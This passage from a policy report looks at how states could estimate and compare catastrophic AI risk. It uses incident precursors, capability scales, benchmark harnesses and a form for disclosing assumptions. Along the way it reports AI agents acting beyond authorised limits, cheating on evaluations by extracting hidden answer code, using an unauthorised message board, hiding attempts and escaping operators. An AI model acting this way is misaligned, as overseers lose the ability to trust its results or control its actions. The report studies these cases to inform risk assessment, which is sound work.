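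Even if State B accepted State A's 0.01, the rate would be very uncertain, because it would depend on a single event. One event in 2,000 system-years is consistent with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6 over that period (a standard 95 percent interval), so the rate of catastrophe could be as low as 0.7 per million system-years or as high as 28. The 30 smallest incidents hardly matter by comparison, since even if State A had underestimated every one of them by a factor of ten, its rate would rise by only a quarter.

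### What AI incident records would need

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) applies precursor analysis to humanoid robots, estimating the probability of an accident from warning signs such as a loss of balance. The estimate rises to about 0.8 when three distinct warning signs coincide. Researchers can check such estimates against actual robot accidents. The records of frontier AI incidents don't yet support a comparable calculation, even for events well short of catastrophe.

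The most basic gap in incident records is exposure, meaning how much the systems were used. The OECD's form has no usable field for it, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, cautions that none of its counts estimates how often such failures happen. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for self-driving cars, though miles driven are an obvious unit of exposure for cars. The system-year, one AI system operating for a year, is a much cruder unit because an agent can do almost nothing in that time or make a million attempts at a difficult task.

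Analysts also need to know about near misses, including those in which a barrier worked. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 public reports of agents acting, or trying to act, outside their authorised limits. None of the reports gives the number of attempts that came before the successful one or the number that a barrier blocked. This is because developers usually write a report after something has gone wrong and describe the attempt that succeeded.

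Laboratory tests show how much incident reports leave out. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, a model attempted a forbidden action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Someone who heard only about the 3 successes would not know that the model tried in nearly every run or that the barrier stopped 20 of the 23 attempts. But most evaluations have the same gap as the incident reports. Of the 102 that Bouke audited, only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones. Bouke is the preprint's only author and did the first round of coding alone, so the exact counts may change, but readers can easily check the omissions in the reports themselves.

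Other industries routinely collect data on near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests collecting the data directly from organisations that use AI systems instead of from public databases. A government could also require the reports by law. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) takes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model, since American nuclear plants must report every activation of the reactor's emergency shutdown system, whether or not anything was close to going wrong. An AI developer could similarly report each time a safeguard shut down an agent. This rule would be much easier to apply than one about events that could "plausibly" have led to harm.

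The NRC can also check that it gets the reports. It permanently stations inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties, so compliance is "virtually absolute", according to Sattison (2004) in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*. No international body has comparable access to AI developers. If a state reported few near misses, the others couldn't tell whether its systems were safe or its developers weren't reporting incidents.

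The hardest step is building a model of barriers that more than one state accepts. The nuclear analysts could look up how each plant's safety systems worked, and four standard event trees covered most of what happened. AI has no standard set of event trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that specialists often dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values to put into them. The La Crosse error suggests that outsiders can be badly wrong about barriers they haven't studied closely. To model an incident in another country, a government would need details of the developer's safeguards, but those details would also help anyone trying to get around the safeguards.

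States could still agree on the structure of an event tree without revealing all of this. They might accept, for example, that every break-out must get past the same four kinds of barrier, and that analysts must say whether they treat the failures as independent. Each state would then enter its own probabilities. In the example of the 40 incidents, the two states would at least learn that they disagreed about the link between the monitoring software and the operator.

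### When the systems keep changing

A reactor runs for decades, whereas developers often replace an AI model within months. By the time analysts have enough system-years to estimate a rate, the model that produced the incidents may no longer be in use. This is a serious objection to estimating future risk from past incidents, and there is evidence for it.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched public sources for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing aims that their users hadn't given them, or showing related behaviour. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with 65 in the first month and 319 in the last. An analyst who used the five-month average of 140 a month would have underestimated the final month by more than half. Incidents grew by a factor of 4.9 over the period, while online discussion of scheming grew by a factor of 1.7, so more posting probably doesn't explain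 all of the growth in incidents. Without data on how much AI systems were used, nobody can say how much of that growth comes from wider use.

The same model can have different incident rates under different conditions. Bouke cites an experiment in which GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of a set of impossible programming tasks, but on only 9 percent when it could flag a task for a human. The mix of tasks also matters. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, agents discussed some of the tasks on a message board they had improvised without permission. Bouke calculates that they were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task that no model had ever solved as one that at least one model had. A single average rate per system-year would therefore hide a large difference between time spent on impossible tasks and time spent on easy ones.

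Nuclear analysts had a milder version of the same problem. Minogue insisted that the first estimate applied only to 1969 to 1979, because plants had changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island. He complained that INPO kept reading it as a forecast. For 1980 and 1981, the programme's estimate was 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, less than a tenth of the lower end of the earlier range. The improvements probably explain part of the fall, but so does luck, since a two-year period without another Three Mile Island was likely to look much safer. The NRC also changed its selection rules and models so often that Sattison considers it inappropriate to infer overall trends in risk from the reports.

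Unlike a pump or a valve, an AI system can also adapt to the barriers themselves. If an agent learns to get past the monitoring software, its earlier failures are weak evidence of how well the barrier will work next time. Bouke points out that analysts who miss hidden attempts will also underestimate the rate, so an agent that became better at hiding could make the record look safer.

But nuclear accidents weren't purely mechanical either. About 38 percent of the significant precursors in the first report involved human error, and people also adapt, improvise and hide mistakes. Risk models handled human behavior badly. They could represent a water supply failing, but not the particular mistakes operators made at Three Mile Island. Studying real events helped partly by revealing what the models had left out. The incident at Rancho Seco, for example, arguably belonged to a class of accident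 that earlier risk assessments had missed altogether. Studying AI incidents can reveal similar gaps, even if the rates computed from them go out of date quickly.

The comparison with nuclear power does not hold for the worst outcomes. About half of the 1982 estimate came from Three Mile Island, a case of core damage that the industry survived and learned from. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that a loss of control over AI may not be reversible, in which case no one could apply the lessons afterward. Governments would have to act on precursors alone, before any loss of control had occurred.

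They could reduce the problem of changing systems by reassessing old incidents whenever a major new model appears. For each incident, analysts would estimate how likely the remaining barriers would be to fail against the new model, given the safeguards now in place. INPO made a similar adjustment when it gave plants credit for later repairs, but it mistakenly compared the result with an estimate about the past. With AI, the adjustment could raise or lower the probability. If State A judged a newer agent three times as likely to get past the barriers that remained after the break-out, the probability for that incident would rise from 0.01 to 0.03. State A's rate would then rise from 5.6 to 15.6 per million system-years without any new incident.

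## Placing AI systems on a common capability scale

Governments can test a new model and assign it a capability level straight away, whereas an incident rate depends on an operating record. If several governments used the same scale, they could agree that models above a certain level need particular safeguards, without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

### How to build a scale

Designers of a capability scale start by choosing domains, such as language, biology or cyberattack, and describing a few levels in each. In a simple cyber version, a level 1 model might explain known software flaws, and a level 2 model might use one to attack an unprotected computer. A level 3 model might find unknown flaws in common programs, and a level 4 model might break into a well-defended company network without help.

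People interpret "well-defended" differently, so designers also need *anchor tasks*, specific tests that fix what a level means. Cybench, which American researchers published in 2024, consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It lists how long the fastest human team took on each, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. A designer could anchor level 3 to puzzles that took the fastest team at least two hours.

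Testers then have to decide how hard to try to draw out a model's best performance, a process called *elicitation*. They choose the prompts, the tools, the amount of computing power and the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 1 out of 10 attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but one who allows 20 independent attempts has an 88 percent chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). Allowing 20 is more realistic if the concern is a criminal who can keep trying unnoticed.

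The scale also needs a rule for assigning a level. Suppose a model passes every level 2 task, 7 out of 10 level 3 tasks and 2 out of 10 level 4 tasks. It is at level 2 if the rule requires passing every task at a level, at level 3 if the rule requires passing most of them, and at level 4 if the rule requires passing only one. A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards has a reason to prefer the first rule.

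### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. The indicators cover nine domains, with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving information the way Google Search does, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the beta.

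The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings, which reflect the state of the art in November 2024.

| Domain | Level | Systems behind the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning software for logistics |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
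| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

No single system has this profile. The experts considered language models typical level 2 systems for creativity, for example, but AlphaZero's surprising strategies brought the domain up to level 3. This makes sense for describing progress in AI as a whole, but a government deciding how to treat one particular model can't look that model up in the table.

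The OECD also describes its rule for assigning levels in two ways. The overview requires a system to show "most aspects" of a level consistently and reliably, while the methodology chapter says that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level. The difference matters for language, where the experts put the best models on the border between levels 2 and 3. Those models had most of the level 3 abilities but still made up facts and reasoned poorly. The "most" rule puts them at level 3, while the "all" rule would probably put them at level 2.

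The experts used good tests where they exist, and relied on their own judgement for social interaction and creativity, which have no formal tests. The OECD hopes to replace some of this judgement with a systematic set of tests, which *From PISA to AI* calls "a PISA for AI", after the exam the OECD uses to compare 15-year-olds in different countries.

The first update was due at the beginning of 2026. In June 2026, the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented a new measure of how closely AI matches the requirements of different jobs, but no new ratings. The published levels therefore still described the AI of 2024. Annual updates would be fast by the OECD's standards, but developers release several generations of models in a year.

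A bigger limitation for estimating catastrophic risk is that the OECD chose its domains to study work and education. Its framework has no scale for cyberattack or biological weapons. An AI system that can't fold a towel rates low on the scale for physical manipulation, even if it can disable a power grid.

### Scales that start from danger

AI developers have scales for such dangers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recounts that sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that companies have since published frameworks with thresholds that trigger precautions. Each company wrote its own thresholds.

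OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two capability levels in each of three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

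Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, have a joint framework of yellow and red lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes red lines as intolerable thresholds and yellow lines as early-warning indicators. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its developer has to suspend development or release.

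Biological weapons are the easiest domain in which to compare these scales.

| Scale | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | High: helps people with basic training make a known weapon | Critical: helps an expert make a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work itself |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could be catastrophic | CB-2: significantly helps expert teams make one far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
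| Google DeepMind (2025) | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow line: a threat scenario that could lead to an unacceptable outcome | Red line: the unacceptable outcome |

High and CB-1 are similar enough that a model would probably reach both at about the same time. But OpenAI compares a model's help with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and a company that used today's tools as its baseline would find less extra help. Google's threshold refers to expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so applying it requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

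Meta's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, puts a model at the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If two companies released equally capable models a month apart, only the earlier one could meet this test. The test is a reasonable way to judge how much harm one more release would do, but it can put equally capable models at different levels.

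The Chinese researchers used their scale on 18 models from China, the United States and France in July 2025. None crossed a red line in any area, and all were also below the yellow line for cyberattack and uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks too. "Cannot rule out" is a common phrase in this field, but it is hard to place on a scale because one government may treat it as yellow and another as green.

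*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) introduced the idea of a yellow line to complement and extend existing policies such as Anthropic's. Chinese and American scales therefore have a common origin and a similar basic structure. Negotiators would have to spend most of their time on the anchor tasks and the baseline.

### GPT-5.6 Sol on seven scales

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, shows how hard it is to move between scales. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated it in June 2026 and judged that it fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement because it would not enable fully automated AI research (METR, 2026).

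| Scale | Position of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- |
| OECD indicators | No rating; the published ratings stop in 2024 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | Below Critical, in METR's judgement |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | No rating; Anthropic uses them for its own models |
| Google DeepMind's critical levels | No rating, for the same reason |
| Shanghai's zones | No rating; the February 2026 tests included the older GPT-5.2 |
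| METR's time horizon | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games | 7.8 percent on the standard setup |

An analyst could try to fill in the OECD row. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the model with solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. The OECD's experts kept language models at level 2 for problem solving because hallucinations made them too brittle, and solving such problems looks far above that level. But the OECD also requires reliability, and METR caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. For knowledge and learning, level 4 includes learning incrementally from the world, so a model that doesn't change after its release would probably stay at level 3, regardless of its mathematical ability.

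An analyst also can't convert one row into another. Knowing that a model is below Critical for self-improvement doesn't tell an analyst how capable it is in biology. METR didn't trust its own measurement, so it based its judgement partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI. Some of the most relevant facts about a model don't belong on a capability scale. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time. This describes what the model tends to do, so it belongs with r, the rate of initiating events. Another model with the same abilities might do it far less.

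### How the test setup changes the result

The three values for METR's time horizon come from a single evaluation. To measure a time horizon, METR times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to the model. It fits a curve for the probability that the model completes a task which takes a person t hours:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half. Requiring higher reliability gives a much shorter horizon. If h is 11.3 hours and β is 1 (an invented value), the model reaches 80 percent success only on tasks of 2.8 hours or less.

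GPT-5.6 Sol made its horizon difficult to measure by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
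| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Suppose a common scale had levels for tasks of a working day (8 hours), a working week (40 hours) and a working month (about 170 hours). The model would be on a different level under each rule. Even under METR's usual rule, the interval runs from less than a working day to a full working week.

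Counting cheating as failure is right for judging whether a company can trust a model with a long programming job, but less obviously right for a danger scale. A model that finds and exploits a weakness in its test environment has shown some of the skill a cyber scale is meant to measure, so the usual rule could lower its level because of behaviour that worries governments.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has a different problem. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore to find the rules and the goal. A model plays through a *harness*, software that passes it the game state and controls what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.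 GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored as follows at different reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the effort setting. The model scored higher with no reasoning effort on OpenAI's preferred harness than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. More effort didn't always help, since the model scored half as much at "low" as at "none" on the Standard harness. Under a rule requiring the highest effort setting, testers would have missed the best result.

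News coverage can easily omit these details. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. Astra is clearly much better in either case, but if two models were closer, comparing scores from different harnesses could reverse their order.

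Governments would have to weigh fairness against caution when choosing a harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same conditions. Even identical conditions may not be fair, since a harness that suits one country's models can hold back another's. Someone who wants to know the worst a model could do should use the best harness anyone has found, because an attacker would. ARC Prize now reports both scores, and governments could do the same.

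A score of 99.9 percent also leaves almost no room for a higher score, so the next model could be ten times as capable and score the same. Designers would then have to add harder anchor tasks, as ARC Prize has done with each new version of its benchmark, and either re-test the old models or give up comparing them with the new ones.

### Why a level is not a risk

Levels have an order but no fixed spacing. The step from level 3 to level 4 may be much larger than the step from 2 to 3, and level 4 is not meaningfully twice level 2. People still do arithmetic with levels. The OECD's new measure of jobs compares AI's levels with the levels each occupation requires, and Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support jobs have the lowest "total gap". Adding gaps into a total seems to treat one step in vision as equal to one step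 in language. That may be good enough for ranking jobs, but not for calculating how often something will go badly wrong.

Models at the same capability level can also pose very different risks. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work at Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, discuss models whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can download. They point out that a developer can't monitor a downloaded copy, withdraw it, or stop people from removing its safeguards, so the same dangerous capability is more likely to lead to misuse in an open model than in one that people can use only through the company's servers. They conclude that open models need lower thresholds for triggering evaluations before release.

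Invented numbers for λ = E × r × b show how large the difference could be. Two models have the same level, and people try to use each one for a major attack 0.002 times per system-year.

| | Closed model, vetted users | Open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E, system-years a year | 100 | 10,000 |
| r, attempts per system-year | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| b, probability that all barriers fail | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
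| λ, catastrophes a year | 0.000002 | 0.02 |

The open model is 10,000 times as dangerous in this example, and its capability level accounts for none of the difference. Tse and colleagues limit their argument to misuse and accidents, leaving out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes it worse.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit the estimated risk. It describes how companies could compare a risk estimate directly with a risk threshold, as other industries do, or use the risk threshold to set capability thresholds. But a company can set a capability threshold correctly only if it has some idea of how capability turns into risk.

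### The levels of driving automation

Carmakers and regulators have used a shared scale for longer. In 2014, SAE International, an engineering association, defined six levels of driving automation. At level 0 the human does all the driving, and at level 2 the car can steer and control its speed while the human supervises. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions but may signal the human to take over. At level 4 it needs no human backup but still drives itself only in certain conditions, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could. The US road safety agency adopted the scale in 2016, and China published a national standard with very similar levels in 2021.

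The scale succeeded because it settled a practical question, whether the human or the system is driving. It doesn't measure how well the system drives. A manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, so a car that crashes often can still be at level 4. A shuttle that crawls around a car park and a taxi that crosses San Francisco at night can both be at level 4, because neither needs human backup in the conditions it was designed for. A higher level isn't necessarily safer. Many engineers worry that level 3 is more dangerous than level 2, because a driver who has been watching a film may have only seconds to take over.

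The levels were still useful for safety regulation. Since 2021, the American agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving systems at level 2 or above. The levels determine which cars the order covers, but the agency still has to collect the crash reports, and it warns that they aren't adjusted for how far the cars drive. An AI scale could serve the same limited purpose by determining which systems' developers must report near misses and exposure. It couldn't separate safe systems from unsafe ones, so politicians would be misusing it if they treated level 3 as "safe" and level 4 as "unsafe".

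### From test scores to probabilities

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, have tried to supply the missing link between a test score and a probability. They built nine models of cyberattacks, using the approach of Murray and colleagues. The method has four main steps:

1. Break an attack into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and estimate the chance of success at each stage without AI.
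2. Pick a benchmark, such as Cybench, and describe the hardest tasks that a given AI model can solve.
3. Ask experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed at each stage with that model's help.
4. Combine the answers in a computer simulation that draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges, so that the result is also a range.

The researchers asked human experts for estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They also used language models in place of experts, which makes it feasible to cover many more attacks but adds another source of error.

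Suppose an attack has four stages and the attacker has the same chance at each. The numbers are again invented.

| Hardest puzzles the AI model can solve | Chance at each stage | Chance of the whole attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI help | 50% | 6% |
| 2-hour puzzles | 60% | 13% |
| 10-hour puzzles | 80% | 41% |

The chance of success doubles at the first step up in capability and more than triples at the next. A government that knew only the levels couldn't have guessed these increases. Small disagreements also change the result substantially. If an expert gave 70 percent for each stage in the last row instead of 80, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would fall from 41 to 24 percent.

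This is the most direct way yet proposed to turn a capability level into part of a probability, and its great advantage is that people can see where the numbers came from. But there is no large record of AI-assisted attacks with known benchmark scores to check the experts' answers against. The answers also go out of date when defenders start using the same models. And a benchmark stops being informative once models solve every task, which is a serious problem for estimating the danger of models more capable than today's. SaferAI's risk models cover cyberattacks, for which decades of experience without AI provide a baseline, but nobody has a comparable baseline for loss of control.

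### Joint tests

National AI institutes have already tested the same models together. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, held its first joint exercise. American, British and Singaporean specialists led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, hallucinations and performance in several languages. They found small differences in method could affect the results, even on fairly simple question-and-answer tests. A second exercise compared models across ten languages, and a third, in July 2025, tested agents, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its organisers were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models.

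These exercises produced shared methods rather than a shared scale. They helped each institute see which of its own practices changed a score, such as how it worded a prompt or how many steps it let an agent take. But China was not a member of the network, so the exercises did not directly help make American and Chinese results comparable.

The two countries test each other's models separately. In September 2025, the US government's AI testing centre published an evaluation that rated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as weaker than American ones. In Shanghai, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Chinese systems, for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an update of the 2025 report. They used Cybench for part of their cyber tests, as SaferAI did for its risk models. The 2025 Shanghai report had used Inspect,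 open-source software from the British government's AI institute, for its tests of agents.

American and Chinese researchers already use some of the same tasks and tools. The two countries' institutes could begin by testing an open-weight model, which both can download and run without asking its developer for access. They could agree on a few dozen harmless tasks, the test harness, the number of attempts and how to treat cheating, then run the tests separately and exchange the full records. Both would be testing identical weights, so any difference in their results beyond chance would have to come from how they ran the tests.

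## Disclosing the assumptions behind national judgements

Two governments could get the same results from the same tests on a model and still disagree about the danger, because the tests don't establish how often agents will escape or how well the safeguards around them will hold. An assumption-disclosure template would show which assumptions they disagree about. Each government could still choose how to state its assessment, whether as a probability, a phrase such as "very unlikely" or an admission that it can't tell.

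There appears to be no intergovernmental template of this kind for AI catastrophe. The closest document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a testing guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This network of AI institutes ran the joint exercises under an earlier name, and its ten members still don't include China. The guide recommends recording the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. But it covers only tests that software can grade, and it excludes the interpretation of results, which governments would probably argue about most. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it is little help in estimating r.

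The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (November 2024) lists six aspects of risk assessment on which the members hope to build a shared scientific basis. The G7 countries back a reporting framework, the Hiroshima AI Process, but it is designed for organisations, not states, to disclose how they reduce risks (Kerry, Kornbluh and colleagues, 2026). The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an arrangement that would suit a form for states. National governments would do most of the analysis and report to the United Nations, which would combine the reports into a global view and could send follow-up questions. The UN already collects national reports this way under some international agreements.

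### A form with nine fields

The table shows what such a form might contain and how two invented states might fill it in. Exposure (E) is in thousands of system-years per year, so E = 10 means 10,000. An "escape" here means an agent is still running on outside computers 24 hours after its operator first tried to stop it.

| Field | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | An AI system's actions kill at least 10,000 people | Same |
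| Period | Calendar year 2027 | Same |
| Pathways | Escaped agents; no others assessed | Escaped agents; biological weapons on a separate form |
| Exposure (E) | 10 | 10 |
| Event rate (r) | 0.01 escapes per thousand system-years | 0.05 |
| Barriers (b) | All fail 1 time in 100 | All fail 1 time in 5 |
| Evidence | Incident reports for r; government exercises for b | Incident reports for r; nine experts for b |
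| Confidence | Medium for r, low for b | Medium for r, very low for b |
| Withheld | Records of the exercises | Names of the experts |

Governments could take several of these fields from STREAM, a standard for how AI developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere. One criterion requires developers to describe the threat they are testing for, including the type of attacker, the method and the AI capability that would make the attack possible. In their model answer, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. If states described their pathways in this much detail, instead of writing an entry such as "misuse by terrorists", readers could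 see which pathways were missing.

Under STREAM, a developer also has to say which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous skill, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In the example answer, a score below 60 percent is strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot laboratory work at an expert's level, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it can. A state could likewise use the evidence field to say what would change its estimate. State A might write that it would raise b from 0.01 to 0.1 if test agents got past the defences of outside networks in more than a third of its exercises. If that happened and State A left b unchanged, the other states would have good reason to ask why.

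### Grading the inputs

On a form, E, r and b look equally solid, even if E comes from company records and b from nine people's guesses. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz devised a notation called NUSAP for this problem. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, apply it to a prediction that the Earth would warm by between 1.6 and 4.5°C in forty years:

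3 °C ±50% [0.5]

The 3 is the numeral, °C is the unit and ±50% is the spread. The 0.5 in brackets is the assessment, a grade from 0 to 1 for how far to trust the number. It comes from the pedigree, in which an analyst gives 0 to 4 points each for the quality of the model, the quality of the data and how widely specialists accept the result. The warming prediction got 2 points for each because it relied on computer approximations and mostly indirect data, and specialists' acceptance of it was only medium. Its total of 6 points out of 12 gives the grade of 0.5.

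A narrow spread doesn't guarantee a good grade. Costanza and colleagues compare this to a marksman with a faulty sight, whose shots land close together but far from the bullseye. For example, State B's nine experts might all put b between 0.15 and 0.25 because they have read the same two papers.

An analyst might grade State B's inputs as follows.

| Input | Model | Data | Acceptance | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
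| Exposure (E) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Event rate (r) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Barriers (b) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Costanza and colleagues give a product the same grade as its lowest-graded factor. State B's λ therefore gets 0.33, and would still get that if perfect incident reporting raised the grade of r to 1. Their rule for sums is less strict: they average the terms' grades, weighted by the size of each term. If a state adds a large, well-understood pathway to a small one that is pure guesswork, the total will still get a good grade.

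Analysts can grade the assumptions behind a number as well as the number itself. For a Dutch environmental agency, van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues traced an estimate of deaths and hospital admissions from ozone back to 24 assumptions (*Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*). Experts picked the 14 most important and scored them on criteria such as how many alternatives the analysts had, whether their peers would have made the same assumption, and how far the choice depended on the analysts' own views and interests. The researchers didn't ask for a consensus, because they considered disagreement between experts part of the uncertainty.

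The question about interests is especially relevant for governments. A state with a large AI industry has an obvious reason to choose a low b and is badly placed to score its own bias. Other states could score that bias instead, and the form could show each of their scores next to the entry rather than an average.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues also plotted how strongly each input affects the result against how well founded it is. They did this for an estimate that paint released 52,000 tonnes of polluting vapour in the Netherlands in 1998, give or take 15 percent. The most troublesome input was an assumption about the polluting content of imported paint. The sales figures had much better support. On the two states' forms, b is the input with a large effect and weak support.

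### Confidence and likelihood

The confidence field could follow the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Its working groups used to express uncertainty in different ways. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), one relied mainly on terms for likelihood, while another combined these with levels of confidence. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all the groups a common language.

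They distinguish *likelihood*, which is a probability, from *confidence*, which is a judgement of how sound a finding is. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on how far the evidence and the experts agree (low, medium or high). A surgeon could put the risk of a complication at 1 percent with high confidence after 50,000 operations, or with low confidence after 100. If one finding depends on another, authors should assess each finding separately, which on the states' form means one confidence level for r and another for b.

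The IPCC's likelihood terms, which run from "virtually certain" (99 to 100 percent) to "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 percent), are too coarse for catastrophes. "Very unlikely" covers 0 to 10 percent, so both states could truthfully use it even though State B's probability is almost a hundred times State A's. Even the lowest term covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in 200,000. States would need to give numbers, or at least orders of magnitude. Mastrandrea and colleagues also prefer a numerical range to the terms when authors know enough to give one.

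The guidance has several levels of precision for authors who know less. If a process is poorly understood, they should describe only the evidence and the agreement. If they know more, they can give the direction of an effect, then its order of magnitude, then a range, and finally a full probability distribution. They should never write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. An official who had no idea about b might enter 0.5. With State A's other inputs, that would give a probability of catastrophe of almost 5 percent a year, and readers would take it for an estimate.

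The guidance also warns that people in a group tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that each member write down an assessment before any discussion. For states, this would mean submitting their forms at the same time. If State B saw State A's 0.01 first, it might enter 0.05 instead of 0.2 to avoid looking alarmist, and the gap between them would shrink though neither had learned anything.

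### A hundredfold disagreement

The formula turns the two states' entries into yearly rates of catastrophe:

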